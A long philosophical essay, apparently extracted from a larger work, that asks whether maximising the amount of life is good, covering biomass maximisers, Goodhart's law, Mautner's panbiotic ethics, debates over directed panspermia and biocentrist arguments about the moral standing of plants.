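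Neither agent keeps any deer, although deer come second on both measures, because each agent spends its entire budget on whatever scores highest, even if the advantage is small. If deer yielded 9.9 kilograms per unit of light, the agent maximising biomass would still choose only trees, which yield 10.

If nitrogen were the only scarce resource, a tonne of it would be enough for about 4 tonnes of carbon in bacteria and archaea, or 156 tonnes in forest plants, on the ratios that Whitman and colleagues use. The difference arises because wood contains very little nitrogen. An agent who wanted the most biomass would therefore choose forest, which yields nearly 40 times as much carbon. The same tonne of nitrogen could supply about a thousand average trees or roughly 200 billion billion plankton-sized cells, so an agent who wanted the highest headcount would choose the cells.

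The derivation makes no assumption about what v measures, and the philosopher Gary O'Brien has applied the same reasoning to welfare. It does assume that each additional individual adds as much as the one before. If the millionth beetle added less than the first, the agent would eventually switch from making beetles to something else. But then the agent would no longer be maximising a headcount. They must value something besides the number of organisms, and variety is an obvious candidate.

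### Several limits, and food

Organisms need more than one resource. Suppose there are also only 900 square metres of ground, each tree or deer takes up ten, and the beetles take up none because they live in bark. Ninety trees now fill the ground and use 9,000 units of light. The other 3,000 units can support 3 million beetles, which brings the total biomass to 93,000 kilograms. There are still no deer, because each would take the place of a tree almost 17 times its weight.

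Two limits allowed two kinds here, and the same pattern holds for any number of limits. If m limits are binding, meaning that the agent uses up all of m different resources, there is always a best solution with at most m kinds. Suppose a mixture has more kinds than limits. The agent can then add some organisms and remove others in proportions that leave the use of every resource unchanged. If this swap changes the total, making it in one direction or the other must increase the total, so the mixture wasn't the best one. If the total stays the same, the agent can keep swapping until one kind runs out. Repeating this brings the number of kinds down to m without lowering the total.

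Real organisms are limited by light, water, nitrogen, phosphorus and space. These limits differ from place to place, so the tree that grows best in the Amazon won't grow best in Siberia. If we treat the light and water of each region as separate resources, the best solution could contain many species, so the argument doesn't predict a planet with only one. It does show that a maximiser has no reason to keep a species unless it helps use the available resources better, and it would be surprising if all 8.75 million species did.

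Food webs add further limits. An agent who wanted deer would also need plants to feed them, and fungi and bacteria to return nutrients to the soil. The mass of producers needed to support a given mass of consumers also varies. On land, plants far outweigh the animals that eat them, but Bar-On and colleagues find that in the sea about 1 billion tonnes of producers support 5 billion tonnes of consumers. They can do so because they regrow within days, while some of the fish that depend on them live for years.

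These dependencies would keep some variety in a maximiser's world, but only as a means to an end. An agent who wanted the most biomass would look after fungi and pollinating insects as far as trees needed them. People would be harder to justify, because the mass of plants has roughly halved since human civilisation began, according to Bar-On and colleagues. Reversing that loss would add as much as 450 billion tonnes of carbon, which is 7,500 times the mass of all human bodies. Perhaps much of it could never grow back, but even a hundredth would outweigh humanity 75 times over. All the world's crops contain only about 10 billion tonnes, so someone who counted only tonnes would have reason to replace wheat fields with forest.

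An agent who wanted the largest number of animals would pay more attention to soil. Van den Hoogen and colleagues found that soil conditions affect nematode numbers far more than climate does, and that the worms are most abundant where soil holds a lot of organic carbon. Almost 39% of them live in tundra and boreal forest. The agent might therefore try to spread cold, peaty ground over as much of the planet as possible. If microbes counted too, the agent would presumably favour bacteria over nematodes, since the carbon in one worm could make a great many bacteria.

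### Goodhart's law

People who want more life rarely have any of this in mind. They are more likely to think of biomass as a sign of something else, such as thriving forests and the animals in them. If they make biomass a target, they make a mistake that economists have studied since 1975, when Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating Goodhart's remark and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

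*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a measure fails: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. It describes them in terms of a goal, which is what someone wants, and a proxy, which is what they measure instead. For a forest, the goal might be a healthy ecosystem and the proxy its biomass.

**Regressional.** A proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for a large error. The heaviest forests in a survey will tend to be healthy, but some will be heavy for unrelated reasons, such as unusually dense wood. If health and error vary equally, are independent and follow a bell curve, a forest that scores 20 points above average on mass will on average be only 10 points above average in health. Picking heavy forests is still better than picking at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019)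 gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests that this form of the problem is the easiest to handle, since we can use statistics to lower our expectations.

The problem is worse when very large errors are fairly common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simple model in which the measure is the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the measure becomes less informative at the top of the range. If extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme values of the goal, a higher score among the highest scores indicates a worse result. A few enormous plantations with hardly any wildlife could cause this reversal in a ranking of forests by mass.

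**Extremal.** A relationship that holds across ordinary cases may not hold outside them. One possible reason is that the model used to describe it was too simple. A straight line may fit forests with 50 to 300 tonnes of wood per hectare quite well even if the true relationship is a curve that flattens out or turns down at 500. Conditions may also change altogether beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low when the wind exceeds the speed they were designed for. In a forest, the canopy might become so dense that almost nothing could grow beneath it. A survey that included no forest that dense would not reveal this.

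**Causal.** Sometimes two things go together because they share a cause. A forest that nobody has logged or burned for centuries has had time to grow large trees and for its animals to settle in. Protecting it from logging acts on the shared cause and is likely to help both. Fertilising the trees, or replacing them with a faster-growing species, can raise the mass as far as the soil allows without making the forest any healthier. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything. Even protection would make mass a weaker guide to wildlife if every forest had the same amount of it, because the remaining differences in mass would come from things like soil and rainfall.

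The failure can also be **adversarial**, meaning that other people respond to the target in ways that defeat its purpose. In a well-known story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, if a government paid landowners for each tonne of wood, some might plant trees on flower-rich grassland, which would add mass but destroy the habitat the scheme was supposed to help.

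Conservationists have worried about this in practice. *Green Plants in the Red* describes an index that tracks extinction risk among all plants using a sample of several thousand species. If conservation programmes favoured the sampled species, the index would improve while other plants did no better. The researchers behind the index think the sample's size and variety reduce this danger, but they don't claim to have removed it.

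### Forest mass as a sign and as a goal

Ecologists who use forest biomass as an indicator avoid most of these problems because they compare existing forests within a familiar range, where the mass usually built up over a long time without anyone trying to raise it. Biomass can still mislead, as the mass of soil animals did in the Amazonian pasture full of earthworms, but ecologists can check it against other evidence. *Making Robust Policy Decisions Using Global Biodiversity Indicators* examines both whether a policy helps biodiversity and whether the chosen indicator reflects the change. It found that both were true for protected areas in Africa.

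Someone who tried to maximise a planet's biomass would lose these advantages. When resources are limited, total biomass is highest once a few kinds of organism have taken everything and most others have disappeared. No ecologist has surveyed a planet in that state, so nobody has evidence that biomass would still go with health there. Any maximiser, not just an unlucky one, is therefore exposed to extremal failure, because pursuing the maximum leads to the kind of world where nobody has tested the proxy.

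Instead of maximising biomass, a country could let some forests regrow, watch what happened to the species in them, and stop if things went badly. This is sensible, and it fits Manheim and Garrabrant's point that extreme interventions can achieve less than moderate ones. But the decision to stop must depend on something other than biomass, which would still be rising. Someone who stops because the birds have gone must care about the birds, or about something that the birds indicate.

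Goodhart's law is not an objection to someone who values living mass for its own sake, because for them biomass is the goal and not a proxy for it. They could consider a planet covered in timber, with no people and few animals, a success. To disagree with them, we have to argue about whether living mass is worth wanting for its own sake.

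## Who has proposed maximising the amount of life, and on what grounds?

Few people who value life have proposed maximising its total mass. The chemist Michael Mautner comes closest. In *Life in the Cosmological Future* (2005) he estimated how much living matter the resources of space could support, and in *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* (2009) he set out his ethics. His "biotic ethics" values the pattern common to all cellular life, in which genes code for proteins that help to copy the genes. His "panbiotic ethics" also seeks to maximise this kind of life throughout space and time.

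### The kilogram-year

Mautner's objective is to maximise

BIOTA = ∫ B(t) dt,

where B(t) is the total mass of living matter at time t and the integral runs over the habitable lifetime of the universe. The name stands for "biomass integrated over time available". Each kilogram of living matter adds one kilogram-year for every year it exists. In a footnote, Mautner writes that the ultimate maximum would come from "converting all matter to biomass and maximizing its longevity".

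| | Kilogram-years | How he gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Life on Earth so far | 10²⁴ | About 10¹⁵ kg alive for 4 billion years |
| Life around the present Sun | 10³⁴ | Comets turned into organisms that last 5 billion years |
| Life in the galaxy | 10⁴⁸ | All ordinary matter turned into organisms |
| Life in the universe | 10⁵⁹ | The same, for 10¹¹ galaxies |

In the last two rows, no stars are left to provide energy, so about one kilogram of organisms in every 29 million must become fuel each year to keep the others alive. Mautner presents these figures as upper limits and does not address whether anyone could reach them.

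He illustrates the unit with a person who weighs 50 kilograms and lives for 100 years, which comes to 5,000 kilogram-years. A five-tonne tree reaches the same total in one year, as do a billion ants weighing five milligrams each. A person who weighed 100 kilograms and lived an otherwise identical life would count twice as much.

Adding up mass over time has one advantage over measuring it at a single moment, because a planet that teems with life for a week and then dies no longer scores higher than one with a modest biosphere that lasts. But the replacement test applies equally to kilogram-years and kilograms. Deaths also don't change the total if something else takes up the mass, so a kilogram of algae that replaces itself every few days scores as much in a year as a one-kilogram tortoise.

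Mautner seems to value duration separately from the integral, at least as a tie-breaker. If living matter wastes away at a fixed fraction k per year, a starting mass M yields M/k kilogram-years in total, however quickly people turn it into organisms. If they converted the whole galaxy at once, the last microbe would die after 3.7 billion years. If they did it gradually, they could keep a population about the size of today's alive for 10³⁷ years. Both histories come to 3 × 10⁴⁸ kilogram-years, so the formula ranks them as equal, but Mautner thinks it preferable for life to last as long as possible.

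He also points out that if nothing were ever wasted, a single bacterium living forever would yield an infinite total and outrank every civilisation that eventually ends. Mautner replies that real organisms always waste something. This is a good answer if we want to predict the future of life, but it helps less in deciding whether kilogram-years make a future good, because even an imaginary immortal bacterium doesn't seem better than a trillion years of civilisation.

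### Algae, bacteria or people

Mautner's tables list the nitrogen content of several kinds of organism and the power that people and bacteria need, so we can work out which organism a maximiser would choose if nitrogen or power were scarce.

| | Fresh weight per kilogram of nitrogen | Mass per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Brown algae | 267 kg | not given |
| Flowering plants | 133 kg | not given |
| Bacteria | 42 kg | 5 kg |
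| People, bodily needs only | 31 kg | 500 kg |
| People in an industrial society | 31 kg | 5 kg |

The nitrogen column uses his figures for dry matter, with the mammal figure used for people, and his assumption that fresh organisms weigh four times as much as dry ones. If nitrogen is the only limit, brown algae yield the most biomass by a wide margin and people yield the least. If power is the limit, people yield a hundred times as much biomass as bacteria, because a human body needs about 2 watts per kilogram and bacteria need about 200.

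Humans lose their lead over bacteria once they have heating, transport and factories. Mautner puts power use in industrial societies at roughly 10,000 watts per person, or 200 watts per kilogram, the same as the figure for bacteria. An agent trying to maximise the amount of life with limited power would therefore want people who used no more energy than their bodies required. Organisms that do hardly anything, such as the bacteria deep below the seafloor, would presumably be better still, as would wood, if it counts as living.

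### From what organisms do to what is good

Mautner grants that all ethics are subjective, but he thinks science can give a life-centred ethics rational foundations. He starts from the unity of life. Every cell has a membrane, uses the molecule ATP to process energy and translates its genes into proteins with the same code, and all life on Earth shares a common ancestor. He adds that life is uniquely complex and could not exist if several seemingly independent laws of physics were slightly different.

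Mautner next relies on the principle that two phenomena are identical in fact if they are identical in everything observable. He calls this observational equivalence, and cites the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in relativity, and Turing's test of intelligence. Organisms needn't plan anything, but they act as if they were deliberately pursuing survival and propagation, so Mautner concludes that this is life's effective purpose. He argues that humans, as living beings, share it. Our purpose is therefore to safeguard and propagate life, and he concludes that acts that support life are good and acts that destroy it are evil.

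Tomasik (2014), who writes about the suffering of wild animals, objects that "the purpose of life" is being used in two senses. It can mean what organisms collectively seem to be trying to do or what we should try to do, and an answer to one needn't answer the other. The logic seems right to me. For example, malaria parasites behave as if their purpose were to spread, but that gives us no reason to help them.

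The inference also has gaps before its ethical step. A cuckoo behaves as if its purpose were to make more cuckoos, at the expense of the warblers whose nests it uses. If behaviour reveals purpose, each organism's purpose is to propagate its own line, not life in general. Nor do organisms behave as if they wanted more mass, since natural selection often favours smaller bodies. Many people use contraception, and some devote their lives to music or prayer, so by Mautner's own principle of observational equivalence, those would be human purposes too.

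Kinship is some reason to care about other organisms, but not to count them by weight. Mautner reports that we share half our genome with yeast, over 90% with mice and over 99% with each other. If shared genes are the reason to care, we should care more about people than about an equal mass of yeast. Complexity doesn't support counting by weight either, because a kilogram of brain is more complex than a kilogram of algae but adds the same amount to the biomass integral.

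Mautner also argues that species that seek to propagate life will survive and those that don't will perish, so we must always pursue survival deliberately. That may be good advice for anyone who wants humanity to last, but the argument shows only that beings with this aim will become common, as weeds do, not that the aim is right. Mautner clearly finds this purpose inspiring, and others are free to adopt it, but they can also reject it without being wrong about biology.

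### Does adding quality change the objective?

Mautner cares about the kind of life as well as the amount. He writes that "the quality of future life also matters", and that we may wish to maximise conscious life in particular. He expects expansion into space to bring new species, advancing civilisations and rich experiences, and he thinks it will require justice, peace and compassion.

The formula contains none of this, and his own figures show that it can make a difference. He calculates that the carbon-rich asteroids could supply either 3 × 10²⁰ kilograms of human bodies (6 × 10¹⁸ people) or 6 × 10²⁰ kilograms of mixed organisms, which would support 6 × 10¹⁵ people if each needed 100,000 kilograms of other life. The mixed option has twice the biomass and a thousandth of the people. If both lasted equally long, someone maximising kilogram-years would have to choose the mixed option, while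 someone maximising conscious life might well choose the all-human one, depending on how many of the mixed organisms were conscious.

Mautner sometimes treats consciousness as a means, writing that the conscious enjoyment of life can further motivate living things to continue it. In that case the objective stays the same, and conscious beings are worth having only while they help produce more biomass. If consciousness matters for its own sake, the objective has to change, perhaps to B + wC, where C is the amount of conscious life and w is how much extra each unit of it counts. Mautner gives no value for w, and the choice between the two uses of the asteroids depends on it. Even with a value for w, a large C could consist of people in constant pain, so he would need another term for how well conscious lives go.

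His ethics also excludes robots, so even one that enjoyed its existence would add nothing to the integral. He holds that replacing humans with robots would eliminate biological life, and that control should stay with biological brains, which have an interest in continuing that life. Humans with redesigned bodies, perhaps smaller ones with organs for photosynthesis, would still count as long as they reproduced through genes and proteins.

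### Seeding other planets

The most practical proposal to come out of this ethics is directed panspermia, sending microbes to lifeless planets in the hope of starting a biosphere there. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, traces the idea of humans doing this to a 1966 book by Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel suggested in 1973 that life on Earth might have begun this way, but advised against infecting other planets until we know more about whether life already exists there. Mautner and Gregory Matloff proposed actual missions later in the decade. Solar sails could carry capsules of microbes to nearby stars or to clouds where new stars are forming, and Mautner would include hardy plant spores and the cysts of microscopic animals to give evolution a start.

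Other supporters don't generally ask for a maximum. In *Greening the Universe*, Owe (2022) makes an environmental case for expansion into space as a continuation of the whole story of life on and from Earth. Continuing that story doesn't require filling every planet with life.

Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, argues from four premises that we have a prima facie duty to spread life beyond Earth, meaning a duty that holds unless something outweighs it. The first is that Earth will remain habitable for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, but life could last far longer elsewhere, since some red dwarf stars shine for trillions of years. The second is that it is better for life to exist than not. The third is that life may be rare in our galaxy. The fourth is that humanity may destroy itself before it sends any microbes, so waiting is risky.

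Sivula supports the second premise by adapting Routley's last man thought experiment. In his version, the last person is a woman who destroys nothing, but all other life will die out after her, and she decides not to make the effort to save fragments of it. Sivula thinks most of us would judge this wrong. If so, that is a reason to want life to continue, but not a reason to want any particular amount of it.

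Sivula then distinguishes three views of additional life that someone who values life might hold: more is always better, more is better but with diminishing returns, or more makes no difference. Only the first fits Mautner's integral. As an example of the second, he suggests that extra life might be valuable because it makes life as a whole harder to wipe out. If each seeded planet independently has a 50% chance of keeping its life for a billion years, the chance that life survives somewhere is 75% with two planets and 99.9% with ten. An eleventh would add only about 0.05 percentage points. Someone with this view has a strong reason to seed a few planets but almost none to seed the whole galaxy, and needn't care how much the microbes on each planet weigh.

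Sivula argues that a person unsure which view is right should lean towards seeding, because it does good on the first two views and only wastes resources on the third. This reasoning works only if no plausible view counts the new life as bad, and he says that no reasonable view prohibits creating life, other things being equal. But he then acknowledges, with two objections, that other things may not be equal.

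One objection to sending microbes to other planets is that they might harm life already there, as rabbits and foxes introduced by people have damaged the ecology of Australia. Sivula thinks technology could reduce this risk. Missions could aim at newly formed planets, or at planets that the physicist Claudius Gros believes are habitable but unable to produce life of their own. Mautner is less worried. If the microbes meet local life, he writes, they may merge with it and generate new biology, and "in either case, life will benefit". That benefit is hard to accept if the microbes wipe out the only other living things in the galaxy. Measured in kilogram-years, though, this would be no loss if the microbes grew to the same mass as the life they replaced.

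### Worlds of suffering animals

Sivula finds the other objection harder to answer. Over billions of years the microbes might evolve into animals that can suffer, and if most wild animals have bad lives, as some researchers believe, seeding would multiply the suffering in the galaxy. O'Brien (2022), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, argues that a mission would probably have negative value for this reason. He thinks structural features of natural selection explain why suffering is so common on Earth, and that we should expect the same elsewhere. According to *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, an unsigned draft that builds on his work, the features he has in mind are scarcity and antagonism.

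O'Brien's second argument, which doesn't depend on adding up pleasure and pain, is that creators have duties to the sentient beings they create, and nobody could fulfil those duties towards animals that will evolve on a distant planet long after the senders are dead. The draft reports his suggestion that we owe our creations a reasonable chance of flourishing, which is a higher standard than a slight surplus of pleasure across the whole population. This second argument strengthens his case, because someone could reject his estimate of the balance of suffering and still accept that launching a biosphere and abandoning it is irresponsible.

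The draft rejects the obvious objection that if wild animals' lives are bad enough to make creating them wrong, we ought to get rid of the ones on Earth. It argues by comparison that we can condemn conceiving a child one intends to abandon without thinking that anyone should kill orphans. Animals that already exist may want to go on living, whereas an unseeded planet has no animals to want anything.

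A supporter of seeding could instead accept the prediction of suffering and claim that a galaxy with life is better anyway. Sivula mentions this reply but thinks it will persuade only people who place a very high value on life's existence. The draft calls it presumptuous to decide that others should be born for reasons unrelated to how their lives will feel to them. That criticism is strong against anyone who says seeding would be good for the animals, but weaker against someone who thinks their existence makes the galaxy better without benefiting them. Someone with the second view still has to say how much suffering a living galaxy is worth. Sivula himself says, in a later passage the draft quotes from *Long-term Future and Non-anthropocentric Value* (2025), that it could be reckless to risk suffering, a vast known bad, for a merely plausible good.

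In his 2022 paper, he concludes that we should refrain from seeding for now, while research continues on whether suffering predominates in nature and whether we could prevent it on a seeded planet. In his dissertation, *Essays in space ethics* (2025), he still thinks we have compelling reasons to safeguard life in this way, but that the result could be extremely good or extremely bad, and again recommends caution.

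### Waiting

Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, compare what two opposed theories, biocentrism and welfarism, imply about a mission to seed life beyond Earth. Biocentrists hold that life has value simply because it is life, so for them seeding spreads something valuable and insures it against disaster on Earth. Welfarists can't assume that new life is an improvement, because that depends on whether sentient beings evolve and how well they live. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg explains that he leans towards one theory and Soryl towards the other, and that most moral views fall between the two.

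Soryl and Sandberg do not favour either theory in their paper. They recommend a temporary moratorium because the facts and the ethics are uncertain, seeding may be irreversible, and no institution coordinates how countries or companies use the technology. They consider a payload consisting of a one-kilogram container of freeze-dried bacterial spores. Sandberg warns that small nations and wealthy individuals may soon be able to afford a mission.

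Anyone who wants as much life as possible has a reason to avoid delay. Centauri Dreams reports a calculation that the expansion of the universe carries three galaxies a year permanently out of our reach, along with about a billion potentially habitable planets. This is a tiny share of the total. Even if only a billion galaxies were still reachable, a century's delay would lose 300 of them, or 0.00003%.

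Extinction is a much bigger worry for a biocentrist. Sivula cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of not surviving the next century. If that is right, and if we would otherwise certainly seed the galaxy, waiting a hundred years would reduce the expected benefit by about a sixth. A biocentrist could reasonably think a moratorium isn't worth that loss. They could also reduce the loss without launching anything, by working to lower the risk of extinction.

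## Does being alive give an organism a claim of its own?

The biocentrists who favour seeding other planets want there to be more life, but most philosophers who defend biocentrism are concerned with how we should treat the organisms that already exist. They hold that every living thing has moral standing because it is alive, so anyone deciding whether to fell an oak has to consider what is good for the oak, as well as for the people who want its timber and the birds that nest in it.

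### From a will to live to biological interests

The theologian and doctor Albert Schweitzer gave biocentrism its best-known slogan, "reverence for life". Singer quotes the argument behind it in *The Environment*, another chapter of *Practical Ethics*. Schweitzer started from what he took to be the most immediate fact of consciousness, "I am life which wills to live", surrounded by other life that wills the same. He yearned for more life and was terrified of annihilation, and he believed that everything alive feels the same, even if it can't express it. So he thought he owed every other will to live the same reverence as his own. For Schweitzer, an ethical person tears no leaf from a tree, and when working by lamplight on a summer evening, keeps the window shut and breathes stifling air so that insects don't singe their wings.

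Singer objects that plants don't yearn for anything or feel terror. Later biocentrists mostly agree and rely instead on the idea that a plant can do well or badly.

Kenneth Goodpaster took this approach in *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978). In *The Ethics of the Environment* (2008), Attfield traces Goodpaster's argument to the central place of beneficence in ethics. If morality is largely about doing good to others, then we should give moral consideration to anything that has a good of its own, and every living thing has one. Goodpaster also separated whether something counts from how much it counts, so he could say that a person and a dandelion both count without saying that they count equally.

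Critics often reply that only conscious beings have interests. In 1981, the philosopher Tom Regan distinguished between taking an interest in something, which means wanting or caring about it, and something being in one's interest, which means that it contributes to one's good. Rain may be in an oak's interest even though the oak takes no interest in anything. Goodpaster quotes the legal scholar Christopher Stone, who thought he could tell whether his lawn wanted water with more certainty than the Attorney General could tell whether the United States wanted to appeal a court ruling.

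Gary Varner gave a detailed account of biological interests in *In Nature's Interests?* (1998). One of his main cases, discussed by MacClellan (2012) in *Minding Nature*, is a young woman called Maude who knows all the risks of smoking and cares about her later years as much as the present, but still wants to smoke. Smoking is bad for her lungs all the same. Varner inferred that not all our interests come from our desires, even well-informed ones, and that it is also in our interest for our organs to perform their biological functions. He defined an organ's function as something it does that was adaptive for the organism's ancestors. An oak's roots and leaves have functions in this sense, so on Varner's account an oak has interests. Attfield, who defended biocentrism in *The Good of Trees* (1981), likewise holds that interests such as health don't depend on feeling or wanting anything.

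### The argument applied to an oak

We can set out the biocentrist's case in four steps.

1. An oak can do well or badly. With enough light and water it grows, resists disease and produces acorns. If someone drives a bulldozer too close, the weight crushes its roots and it may die.
2. These things are good or bad for the oak itself. A neighbour who wants a better view might be glad of the crushed roots, but they are still bad for the oak.
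3. If something has a good of its own, we ought to take that good into account for its own sake.
4. So we ought to take the oak's good into account for its own sake.

The first two steps are fairly secure. *Plants in Ethics* (Kallhoff, 2022) uses "flourishing" for the good life of a plant, and notes that the concept has an empirical side, which botany explains, and an evaluative one. Most of the disagreement is about the third step, because it goes from a fact about oaks to a demand on people.

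Paul Taylor, whose *Respect for Nature* (1986) is the fullest statement of biocentrism, accepted that the third step doesn't follow from the first two. In his earlier essay *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (1981), he wrote that we can say without contradiction that something has a good of its own but no "inherent worth", his term for the kind of value that makes moral agents owe it consideration. He thought we would accept the third step if we adopted what he called the biocentric outlook on nature, which consists of four beliefs: humans are members of the Earth's community of life on the same terms as other species, living things depend on each other, each organism is a "teleological center of life", and humans are not superior to other living things.

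Taylor used "teleological centre of life" to mean a unified system of activities directed towards the organism's own preservation and well-being. The organism need not be conscious. He argued against human superiority on the grounds that we judge it by human standards. We rank mathematics above speed because mathematics matters in human lives, but a cheetah would die if it ran as slowly as a person. He compared the belief that people have more inherent worth than other organisms to the belief that aristocrats have more than commoners. He concluded that, since nobody has shown any species to be higher or lower, all living things have the same inherent worth.

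This conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Failing to show that people have more worth than oaks is not the same as showing that the two have equal worth. A person could also give up every belief in human superiority and still doubt that oaks have any inherent worth. MacClellan similarly objects that Taylor argues at most that it is rational to adopt the biocentric outlook, which is weaker than showing that we ought to adopt it.

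Varner argued for the third step by starting from the human case. He claimed that biological interests are part of what makes people matter, and that plants matter too because they have biological interests. MacClellan replies that the same reasoning would prove that very dark chocolate is delicious, since cacao is part of what makes milk chocolate delicious. Perhaps biological interests matter only in a being that also has feelings. Varner later called the central argument of his chapter "utterly and fatally flawed", because he had come to think that a theory based on desires could explain cases like Maude's.

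Other biocentrists appeal directly to our judgement. In 1982, Donald Scherer imagined three planets that we could destroy: Lifeless; Flora, whose organisms photosynthesise, repair themselves and reproduce; and Fauna, whose organisms also move and perceive. Attfield says most people would see nothing intrinsically wrong with destroying Lifeless but would judge differently about Flora, though he accepts that not everyone would. As with Warren's virus, people who want to save the plants may have reasons other than the good of each plant. Varner raised a similar doubt about a version of the last man case in which the man cuts down the last elm. He thought our disapproval had more to do with the elm's rarity than with its moral standing.

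### Does a tree have a point of view?

Sentientists hold that a being has moral standing only if it can feel. Singer defends this by asking what it is like to be a possum drowning in a flooded valley. We can't answer precisely, but "It must be horrible" is a sensible reply. If we ask what it is like to be a tree dying because its roots are under water, there is nothing to describe. Flooding is bad for the tree, but the tree has no point of view from which it could be bad.

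Taylor thought that being alive gives an organism a claim of its own. He wrote that people who study an organism closely can learn to look at the world from its perspective, judging each event by whether it helps or hinders the organism. But we can judge events this way even if the organism has no perspective. A mechanic can judge that road salt is bad for a car's bodywork, though the car has no perspective either. What Taylor calls a tree's standpoint seems to be a standard that we apply to the tree.

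Biocentrists can answer that unfelt harms matter in people too. A tumour is bad for someone long before it hurts. That's true, but sentientists can explain it, because the tumour will probably cause pain or cut short a life the person would have enjoyed. To separate the two theories, we would need a case of harm to a body that will never have experiences again, such as that of a permanently unconscious patient. Many people think we should treat such patients with care, but it is hard to say how much of this is concern for the body's biological good and how much is respect for who the patient was, or for the family.

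Singer also asks how we could weigh the good of one plant against that of another. Most people would rather save a two-thousand-year-old Huon pine, a Tasmanian conifer, than a tussock of grass. He suspects this is because the pine is old, large and beautiful, and would take so long to replace. None of these reasons is about whether flourishing matters more to a pine than to grass.

These arguments leave biocentrists without the most natural explanation of why harm matters, which is that it matters to the one who suffers it, and they haven't found another that is nearly as convincing. But the arguments don't prove sentientism, because someone can understand that an oak feels nothing and still think it wrong to kill one for no reason.

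### Cars, missiles and copied organisms

An oil change is good for a car much as rain is good for an oak. If having a good is enough for moral standing, we seem to owe cars consideration, which almost everyone finds absurd. Singer adds that if plants "pursue" their good, we might as well say that a river strives to reach the sea, or that a guided missile's good is to blow itself up along with its target.

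Biocentrists can distinguish an oak from a river more easily than from a guided missile. Nothing in a river is organised to keep it flowing, whereas an oak seals its wounds and grows new roots towards water. A missile is organised around a goal, so biocentrists have to explain why that goal doesn't count. Taylor argued that we can't explain why oil is good for a machine without mentioning what people use the machine for, whereas we can explain what is good for an oak without mentioning anyone else. Varner argued that natural selection, rather than a designer, supplies the oak's goals. Its roots absorb water because roots that did so helped earlier oaks survive and reproduce.

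Varner's answer excludes cars, but it makes an organism's interests depend on its history. MacClellan quotes a case from the philosopher Dale Jamieson in which two organisms are exact duplicates, but one is the product of natural selection and the other was made by a biotech company. It would be strange if only the first had interests. MacClellan adds that when a useful new organ first appears by mutation, it has not yet helped any ancestors, so on Varner's definition it isn't in the first owner's interest for the organ to work. It would be in the offspring's interest, even though their organ is the same.

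It's also doubtful that natural selection favours what is good for the individual. An agave, a desert plant, grows for many years, flowers once and dies. Its ancestors' reproductive success depended on flowering, but it's hard to see how flowering is good for a plant that dies from it.

Taylor's answer avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on where an organism came from. But it might also apply to some machines. MacClellan imagines partly organic solar panels that grow, reproduce and accumulate copying errors, until what is good for them has nothing to do with what their makers wanted. They would have a good of their own without feeling anything. Taylor left open in 1981 whether goal-directed, self-regulating machines could have such a good, and a biocentrist could accept that these panels have moral standing. That seems consistent, but it makes moral standing depend on being a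 self-maintaining system, of which living things are only the most familiar kind.

### Having a claim and adding to a total

Even if these objections all fail and every oak has a claim on us, it doesn't follow that a world with more oaks is better. Every child has a claim to be fed and looked after, but this doesn't mean that people should have as many children as they can feed. That claim is about how to treat a child who exists. Likewise, a duty to consider the good of an existing oak doesn't imply a duty to bring another oak into existence.

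Taylor's definitions mostly fit this reading. In the 1986 book, as MacClellan quotes it, an organism has inherent worth if a state of affairs in which its good is realised is better than an otherwise similar one in which it is not, whether or not anyone values or benefits from the organism. This definition compares a healthy oak with an unhealthy one, not with the absence of the oak. Taylor also said in 1981 that the good of a whole population is to maintain itself from generation to generation, with the average good of its members at the best level its environment allows. That average can rise as numbers fall, as it may well do if half the saplings in an overcrowded wood die and the rest grow strong.

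It is less clear whether Taylor's theory implies that more organisms means more value. He thought that the realisation of each organism's good has intrinsic value, which might suggest that two flourishing oaks contain more value than one. But he added that we should pursue this good for the sake of the organism whose good it is. Nobody can plant an oak for its own sake in the way they can water one, because before it exists there is no oak to benefit.

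This reflects a more general distinction between promoting a value, which means trying to bring about as much of it as possible, and respecting it, which means treating the things that have it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes a similar division in what philosophers mean by moral status. For utilitarians, a being has moral status if its welfare counts in calculating which action produces the most utility. For others, it has moral status if there are reasons to act for its sake that come before this calculation and may conflict with it.

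A forester could fell one healthy oak to make room for three young ones. She should do so if her goal is to have as many flourishing trees as possible. But if she respects each tree, she has a reason not to, because the three new oaks do nothing for the one that died. A forester with this respect might still fell the oak to build a shelter, but she wouldn't think the new trees made up for its death.

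*Extract 1* (2011), a teaching text on ethical theories and the environment, classes Taylor's biocentrism as deontological, meaning based on duties rather than on producing the best outcome. Taylor left this open in his 1981 essay, but gave non-maleficence (not doing harm) and non-interference as examples of duties. *Duties and Priority Principles of Taylor's Biocentric Egalitarian Individualism*, a set of teaching notes, describes other duties to share resources fairly, such as leaving some of a river's water for the organisms that live in it. Taylor also argued for a vegetarian diet on these grounds. In his view, plants have as much inherent worth as animals, but growing crops for people takes far less land than growing them for livestock, so it leaves more for other species. None of these duties requires people to maximize the number of organisms on the land.

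Taylor holds that every organism has equal worth, but not that we ought to produce as much of this worth as possible. If he held both, the best world would be the one with the most organisms, and we ought to be breeding bacteria.

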